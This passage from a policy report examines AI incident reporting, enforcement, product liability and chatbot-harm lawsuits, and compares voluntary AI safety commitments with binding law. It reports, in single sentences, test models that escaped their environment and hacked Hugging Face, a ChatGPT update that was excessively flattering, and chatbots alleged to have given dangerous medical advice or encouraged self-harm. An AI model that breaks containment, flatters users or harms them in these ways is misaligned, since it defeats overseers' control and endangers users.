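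Such guidance can be more practical than a statute because it can explain how to monitor a particular type of tool. But a nurse has no right to make a hospital follow it. A negotiated agreement is firmer than guidance. Pekarek and Healy describe a January 2026 agreement between Microsoft and the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) that gives unions a say over new technology before it affects workers. They welcome it but note that such voluntary deals cover only a limited group of workers.

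### Employers' objections

Employers in New South Wales objected most strongly to the Act's breadth and to union access. Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) warned that the bill covered basic scheduling software and company emails. Parliament responded by removing "software" from the definition, but Mallesons still considers its reach unclear. "Automation" could describe a spreadsheet that adds up hours. The breadth is less of a problem for the duties than for inspection, because a harmless spreadsheet needs almost no safeguards.

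Some lawyers object instead that the new duty is unnecessary because the old one already covered software. Sophie Cotsis, the minister responsible, replied that the bill makes clear that managers who delegate tasks to an algorithm remain responsible for the human impact if it causes harm. This clarification is a modest but real benefit if managers had assumed that the software's supplier was responsible.

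Lander & Rogers' *NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026) expects that some businesses will have to change their IT, purchasing and record-keeping, and notes that systems used in several jurisdictions must comply with different privacy laws. Ten industry bodies issued a joint statement against the bill, and Dynamic Business reported that it had no regulatory impact statement. The government should have estimated the bill's cost. However, the "reasonably practicable" limit protects small firms from wildly disproportionate expense, and the Gap stores sold more after they improved their schedules. The minister must review the Act if Australia's national model safety laws come to cover the same matters, which could reduce the differences between states. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that an official review of those laws in October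 called for a national strategy on AI at work.

The objection about trade secrets is the most persuasive. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood 2026, for Business NSW) gives the example of building firms that run everything through one portal. A union official who looks up how such a firm allocates work might also see its profit margin on wages, or learn that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, which would be useful in a dispute. Pekarek and Healy reply that the power covers only suspected safety breaches and is subject to the regulator's guidelines, and that a worker could hardly prove an algorithm unsafe without access to it.

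The guidelines could satisfy both sides in most cases. To investigate the warehouse, an official needs the targets, the rules for setting them, each shift's start and finish times, and the record of recent changes. The firm could export these with workers' names removed and have someone who knows the software answer questions. The official wouldn't need the source code, the firm's profit margins or a password to the whole system. If the exported data looked incomplete, a government inspector could examine the full system under a duty of confidentiality.

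## Reporting incidents, enforcing the rules and compensating the injured

Safeguards and inspections will always miss some hazards. When a missed hazard injures somebody, the company usually has to report the injury, a regulator decides whether to act, and the injured person has to claim compensation. These steps all depend on somebody linking the injury to the AI system.

### Who must report what, and how fast

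The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death and serious harm to a person's health (quoted in European Commission draft guidance, 2025). Because of the word "indirectly", the definition can cover tools that only give advice. If a nurse sends a patient home because of a wrong triage score, the nurse's decision does not take the case outside the definition.

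The European Commission's *Article 73*, the amended text of the reporting rule, gives the developer of a high-risk system 15 days to report an incident after the developer or deployer learns of it, or 10 days if somebody has died. Other rules differ in whom they cover and in their deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system to the national authority | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
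| EU device law | Device maker to the national authority | Serious incidents with the device | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious security breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
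| US device rules | Device maker to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US device rules | Hospital to the maker, and to the FDA for deaths | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| US crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles to the vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA | Crashes | 5 days for serious ones; monthly for many others |
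| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most capable models to a state office | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the first duties for high-risk systems begin. For AI medical devices, it adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already requires reports of injuries.

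The Californian and New York laws set short reporting deadlines but are aimed at disasters. California's list of reportable incidents includes a death caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Harm to a patient whom a chatbot told to stay at home would almost certainly not count, nor would the suicide of a teenager after months of using a companion app.

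The EU's code of practice may be the only text in the table that covers such a death, because it applies to models whatever people use them for. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents excludes general-purpose models, so it does not help a developer decide whether one user's suicide counts as a serious incident. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the consultation on that draft opened on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the final guidance was due.

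Article 73 also protects evidence. A developer must investigate and correct the fault, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. With a chatbot, keeping the evidence can conflict with protecting other users, who need the fix immediately. The sensible solution is to save a copy of the faulty version, with its system prompt and settings, tell the regulator and then replace the faulty version.

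### Why reports miss most injuries

Under Article 73 and the US device rules, the reporting deadline starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never looks for injuries will have few to report.

As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot's bad advice seriously injures 200 people in a year. One in five of them mentions the chatbot to a doctor, one in ten of those doctors tells the developer, and the developer finds a likely link in half of those cases. The number of reports is:

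200 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2

If a news story doubles the share of patients who mention the chatbot, reports can rise even if the chatbot has become safer.

Under-reporting is an old problem with medical devices. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. Hospitals had no legal duty to report then, and the figure is surely higher now, but companies still miss deadlines. In a 2025 *BMJ* study of about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports, Alexander Everhart and colleagues found that roughly 71% had arrived within 30 days and 9% had taken more than 180 days.

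Tracing an injury to a model's output is harder than tracing it to a broken pump. An investigator needs the conversation, the model version and system prompt, evidence of what the person did next, and the medical record. The user, the developer, a product company and a hospital may each hold one of these. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so asking it again shows only what it might have told the patient. If the user deleted the conversation and the developer kept no copy, nobody may be able to establish whether the output led to the injury.

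Voluntary databases fill some of the gaps. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public, and the OECD's incident monitor automatically scans news articles. Both can include incidents involving a companion app that no reporting law covers. They help identify new kinds of hazard but, like case reports, can't show how common an injury is.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. If regulators in several countries adopted the same items, they could recognise when the same fault had occurred in more than one country. No company has to use the framework, and it doesn't give anyone the power to demand a chat log.

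Aviation has a better voluntary system. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, who can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. A similar scheme for AI might persuade a hospital to report that an AI scribe invented a drug name and a nurse caught the error in time. The scheme would have to exclude deliberate concealment, as NASA's excludes crimes and accidents.

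### Recalls, orders and fines

Companies start most recalls themselves, often after a regulator has asked questions. The FDA can order a device recall if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death, but it rarely needs to. NHTSA can order a recall for a vehicle safety defect, but Waymo filed its recalls this autumn itself. In the EU, the authority that receives an Article 73 report must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include withdrawing a product that presents a serious risk.

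Recalling a chatbot is technically easy because the developer can change it for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it days later. No regulator ordered the withdrawal, and in most countries it isn't clear which regulator could have.

The maximum fines vary widely. Breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and breaking one of the bans can cost it up to €35 million or 7%. California's maximum under its rules for the most capable models is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2025, failing to comply with NHTSA's crash-reporting order could cost about $28,000 a day, up to roughly $139 million.

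Regulators have used such powers over AI, but mostly under laws written for something else. The clearest case involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

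On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which stopped the cars, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 for the incomplete reports, a trivial sum compared with the billions the company had cost its owner, General Motors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Chatbot developers don't need a permit to operate, so their regulators lack the power that worked best against Cruise.

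In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The legal grounds were privacy failings, including the lack of effective age checks. Data protection law allowed the authority to act quickly, without proving that the app had injured anyone, but gave it no power to decide whether Replika's conversations were safe.

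A court can also issue an urgent order in a private lawsuit. In April 2026 a California judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend claimed that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her. The judge ordered this protection for her without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault.

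### Compensation under the EU's new directive

Fines go to governments, so an injured person needs a separate claim for compensation. In the EU, a new directive on defective products will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive will still cover older ones.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use, how the company presents it and how it may learn after release. Medically recognised psychological damage counts as an injury, so the directive covers some of the harm attributed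 to companion chatbots.

Most patients could not prove a defect in a language model by themselves, so the directive helps them in two ways. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
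- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies to very complex products. If a defect or causal link remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, but the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

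When several companies supply parts of an AI product, an injured person may be able to claim compensation from more than one of them. For example, a transcription model might invent a drug name, which a note-taking product copies into a patient's record, and the patient might then react badly to the drug the pharmacist supplies instead. The makers of the note-taking product and the defective transcription model could each be liable for the whole injury, and would then have to divide the compensation between themselves.

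The claim over the symptom chatbot may depend largely on a 2021 ruling about a newspaper. An Austrian newspaper column recommended horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued. The EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such from what counts as a product. The chatbot's developer will probably argue that its answers are information too. The patient can reply that the defect is in the software, which reliably produces dangerous advice for certain symptoms. The patient has the better argument, because otherwise making software a product would achieve very little where the software's only output is text, but the court has yet to decide.

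### How American claims work

American law offers three main routes for holding a company liable. A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. A strict product liability claim can succeed even if the company was careful, but it requires a defective design or an inadequate warning. A consumer protection claim concerns deceptive or unfair business practices. State attorneys general can usually bring one for civil penalties without proving that the deception injured any particular person, which is a large advantage when causation is so hard to show.

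Whether a chatbot is a product is still in dispute. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product claims to proceed because they concerned specific design features (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Courts have split on the same question about social media. OpenAI now makes the same argument about ChatGPT as Character.AI made about its chatbot, including in a Florida federal court, where it asked the judge to dismiss three suits over a 2025 university shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

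A family that lost this argument could still sue for negligence. In the coordinated Californian litigation over social media, a judge ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim continue.

Companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people supply. The law fits chatbots poorly because the model composes the reply itself. Claimants also avoid it by alleging design flaws, such as flattery or a missing safeguard, instead of challenging individual sentences.

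The opacity of AI models may be a more serious obstacle for claimants. In many states, someone who alleges a defective design must show that a safer one was feasible. National Law Review notes that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how opaque such models are. But a claimant does not have to explain every word of a reply, and could point to a safer design such as an earlier version that flattered users less or a crisis detector that works over several days. In California, a claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

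American claimants have had broad rights to obtain documents from the other side for decades, and the EU's directive brings European claimants closer to having the same rights. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that American claimants will request safety evaluations and records of red-teaming (pre-release attempts to make a model misbehave).

### Where the lawsuits stand

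As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused someone's death. Everything below about what the chatbots did is therefore an allegation unless a company has admitted it.

| Case | Main allegation | Company's reply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT helped a 16-year-old towards suicide | He misused it, and it repeatedly referred him to help | Undecided; part of a coordinated Californian proceeding |
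| *Garcia* and four related Character.AI cases | Chatbots led teenagers to suicide or other psychological harm | The chatbot is a service, and its output is protected speech | Settled without a finding of fault |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI sold a dangerous product as safe | It has built protections for young users and continues to improve them | In state court; request for a temporary injunction filed in September |
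| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT hurt children, and OpenAI misled the public about its safety | No system is perfect, and teenagers get special protections | Filed on 14 October; no findings |

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI called the death a tragedy, and its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. They also argued that he had broken the terms of use and disguised his intentions to bypass the safety filters, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)).

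The hundred referrals could help either side, because they suggest both that a safeguard was working and that the conversations continued even though the software had detected danger about a hundred times. A jury would need the whole transcript to judge which matters more.

In February 2026 a Californian court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, although Adam's father had opposed this. By 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In that family's case, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib allege that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he wrote about suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the chatbot had made his son believe someone with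 his character was bound to suffer.

A separate federal case against OpenAI concerns a man who murdered his mother and then died by suicide in 2025. A judge refused to let the state proceedings delay the case (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling was procedural and is not evidence that OpenAI was at fault.

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the *Garcia* case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The settlement ended years of litigation for the families but left other families without a precedent on whether the chatbot was defective. The day after it was filed, Kentucky sued Character.AI in the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’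 Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The state had opened a criminal investigation in April. In September, a federal judge sent the civil case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The injunction would go much further than any safeguard in the chatbot laws, and the state would have to justify it before the case went to trial.

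On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states want penalties, damages and orders that change how ChatGPT works. They also want limits on developing models that can improve themselves, a demand that has little to do with the injuries to children.

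OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. It added that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures don't refute the allegations, which are about teenagers who use ChatGPT far more than average. If 99 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on it and one spends eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

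The states have reason to expect a settlement. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hidden the risks, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Levy puts the figure at $18 billion. Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children. A settlement of that size could change ChatGPT long before an appeals court decides whether it is a product.

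### One injury under both systems

In another invented case, a developer releases a version of a general-purpose chatbot in January 2027. In March, a 50-year-old woman tells it that she has been short of breath since a long flight and that her calf is sore. It answers that she has probably strained a muscle and should see a doctor next week. Two days later she collapses with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. She survives with lasting heart damage.

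Real claims are similar. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

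| What she must deal with | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect; answer the argument that its reply was only information | Persuade the court that it is a product with a defective design or warning, or prove negligence |
| Causation | Prove the link, or show that it is likely and that full proof is excessively difficult | Prove that the advice was more likely than not a substantial factor |
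| Damage | Medical costs, lost income, and pain and suffering if national law compensates it | The same, and punitive damages if the company consciously disregarded people's safety |
| Defence | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available; she was partly at fault | The chatbot isn't a product; she misused it; she was partly at fault |

To show a defect, her lawyer would ask for the developer's tests on embolism. If the chatbot recommended waiting in 30 of 100 similar cases, the error was not isolated. The developer would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, since independent researchers had been publishing tests of under-triage for a year.

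Causation is where she could lose. Suppose that 10% of patients like her suffer lasting heart damage if a hospital treats them at once, and 40% do after a two-day delay. Of every 40 patients damaged after a delay, about 10 would have been damaged anyway, so the delay is responsible in three-quarters of cases. But the chatbot caused the delay only if she would have gone to hospital after good advice. If the chance of that was 60%, the probability that the chatbot's advice caused her injury is:

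0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

In California she would fail, because 45% is less than an even chance. But if the chat log showed that she had asked whether to go to the emergency department that night, a court might put the chance that she would have gone at 90%. That would raise the result to 68%, and she would win on this point. Both sides therefore have a strong interest in whether the developer kept the log, because one line in it could decide the case.

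The EU's presumption would help her with the technical questions about the model, but perhaps not with this one. She would have to show that the link is "likely". The directive sets no percentage for that word, and 45% may not be enough. Some national courts, such as those in France, can instead award part of the compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

The developer would point to its disclaimer. In the EU, a company can't use its terms to exclude or limit liability under the directive, though a prominent warning may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect. In California, the developer could cite the disclaimer to argue that she misused the chatbot, but that argument is weak if the developer knows that millions of people use it the same way.

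The other running examples have simpler routes to compensation. If a self-driving car injures a cyclist in Britain, the car's insurer normally has to compensate the cyclist, who doesn't have to understand the software. The insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer. An American warehouse worker with an injured back would usually claim workers' compensation without proving fault, but in exchange generally can't sue the employer. A fund or compulsory insurance could compensate chatbot users in a similar way, though the fund or insurer would still have to decide which injuries a chatbot caused.

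### When a broken promise becomes evidence

A voluntary commitment does not by itself create a legal duty, but a court can treat it as evidence that a company deceived people or was careless.

In their suits, the eight states primarily accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it put up a façade of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states cite the minimum age OpenAI claimed for its app and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they allege it never fulfilled. Florida similarly alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

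Precise claims are the easiest for regulators to challenge. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2024 to disclose how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about known risks. That year the US Federal Trade Commission also took action against Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The commission alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what its scanners could detect, and that one scanner had missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

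Writing "We take safety seriously" carries much less legal risk for a company, because courts tend to treat it as sales talk. A promise about the future is also harder to challenge than a false figure, because plans change and breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive. The states would normally have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep its pledge, or that it let people go on believing the pledge after abandoning it. They may also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers. Few parents can have chosen ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power, so I expect the pledge to help the states less in court than a promise made directly to parents would.

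In a negligence case, a company's promise can show that it knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. Suppose a developer publishes a policy of testing every release on conversations of 200 messages, then skips the test to meet a launch date. If a user dies after a long conversation, the policy makes it hard for the developer to argue that the test was unnecessary or impossible. Breaking the policy does not prove negligence on its own, because a company can set itself a higher standard than the law requires.

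A company's promise can occasionally create a legal duty. American courts may hold a company liable if it undertakes to protect someone, does so carelessly, and people rely on that protection. For example, if a company promises parents that its app will alert them to a crisis, a father may stop checking his daughter's phone. If the app then fails to alert him, he is worse off than if the company had promised nothing.

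Under EU consumer law, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can be a misleading practice if the company advertises that the code binds it, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect consumers' decisions. Most of the Paris Call would fail this test because of phrases such as "where appropriate". A promise to publish test results for every model by a set date could pass.

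The obvious objection is that this punishes companies for promising anything. A lawyer who reads the Texas settlement may well advise a developer to replace its published error rates with vague descriptions. Regulators can reduce this incentive by requiring developers to disclose the important information, so that saying nothing is no longer the safest choice.

To avoid discouraging repairs, American evidence law already generally bars an injured person from using a company's later improvements to a product to prove that the company was negligent. California courts do allow such improvements as evidence of a defect in strict liability cases. OpenAI launched parental controls a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it. Under these rules, his parents could use the controls as evidence of a defect in a strict liability claim, but generally not as evidence of negligence.

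## Comparing voluntary commitments with binding rules

A promise or a law can succeed by producing compliance on paper, changing a company's practice or reducing the number of people hurt. The developer of the symptom chatbot complies on paper if it publishes a policy of testing every release on emergencies. Its practice changes if it runs the tests and fixes the faults they expose. The policy prevents injuries if fewer people then delay going to hospital. A company that never runs the tests complies only on paper, and one whose tests leave out asthma may change its practice without preventing injuries.

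Nearly all the evidence on how AI companies respond to voluntary commitments and binding rules concerns their documents, because outsiders rarely see their work. Nobody has a reliable count of injuries caused by chatbots. A fair comparison must also account for what companies would have done anyway, since a company may have already planned to take the steps it promised or that a law later required.

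### The White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, to publicly report the models' limits, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model. The commitments covered only generative models more powerful than those already in use, so they did not cover a companion app built on an older model.

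In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for what each of 16 companies had published about its own conduct by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

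A company that scores zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. A company that kept 24 of its 30 promises but published evidence for only 16 would score 53%, the same as the average.

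The scores can also be too generous. On the indicator for protecting children, any documented step could earn the point, however little it achieved. The scores also have no baseline for what companies would have done without making a commitment. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, but they were also some of the richest developers and might have done the same work anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, so that outsiders can see what they changed because of it.

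### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a more specific set of promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework would define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

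The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check, but shortly after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from only 12 signatories (60%). Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

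*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, so outsiders could rarely show that a company had broken its commitments.

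The assessment sets a demanding benchmark for such a young field, and it measures what companies wrote rather than what they do. But a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. The median score is low partly because companies haven't adopted one another's better ideas.

The companies have since revised many of these frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version dropped the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", making the threshold much harder to breach.

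The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. But a long list of additions can conceal the loss of one important promise, so Zhu's other finding matters more. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. They left 70% of weakenings unclear, compared with 52% of improvements.

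The Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes publicly. xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu examined, which seems inconsistent with that promise.

Language models did most of the coding in Zhu's study, and no second person checked it independently. Different models' labels differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. The finding about weakening was more consistent when Zhu changed the coder.

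### How well companies follow binding rules

The best-studied binding rule on AI covers hiring rather than health, but it shows how a law can fail at the first stage. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

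Many employers appear to be breaking the law by not publishing audits, but nobody can be sure. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool is exempt.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

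California's SB 53, the first American law on the most capable ("frontier") models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. Zhu found no sign that companies identified changes more clearly once they had to justify them. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three pairs of framework versions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five pairs completed afterwards. The sample is too small to show that the law had no effect, but a company can satisfy the law with a general explanation that doesn't list the changes.

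In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach of SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 enforces whatever the company wrote, so vague wording also gives the company a legal defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

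SB 53's scope proved too narrow within months. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company did so voluntarily (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The EU's rule on serious incidents might not have covered it either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that harm to "property" in that rule seems to mean harm to physical objects, and nothing physical was damaged. American state attorneys general relied instead on ordinary consumer and privacy law to demand answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

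A fair comparison of voluntary commitments with binding rules should count postponed, narrow and unenforced laws as well as broken promises. No one appears to have published a systematic check of SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, and companies' first annual reports on crisis referrals aren't due until July 2027. The EU's duties for high-risk systems can't have prevented any injuries so far, because the EU has postponed them.

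There is good evidence that enforcing a safety law can prevent injuries, but it comes from ordinary workplaces. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that it could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more in the inspected group, and the cost of injuries by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs. Both groups were under the same law, so the difference came from the inspections, of which there were almost none under New York City's hiring law.

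### When promises become law

Legislators have started to write AI companies' own promises into law. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes the legislature's reasoning that the major developers already published frameworks, but "not all developers" reported consistently or in enough detail.

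The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but doesn't specify in detail how. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides those details. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

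| | In force | What it requires | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
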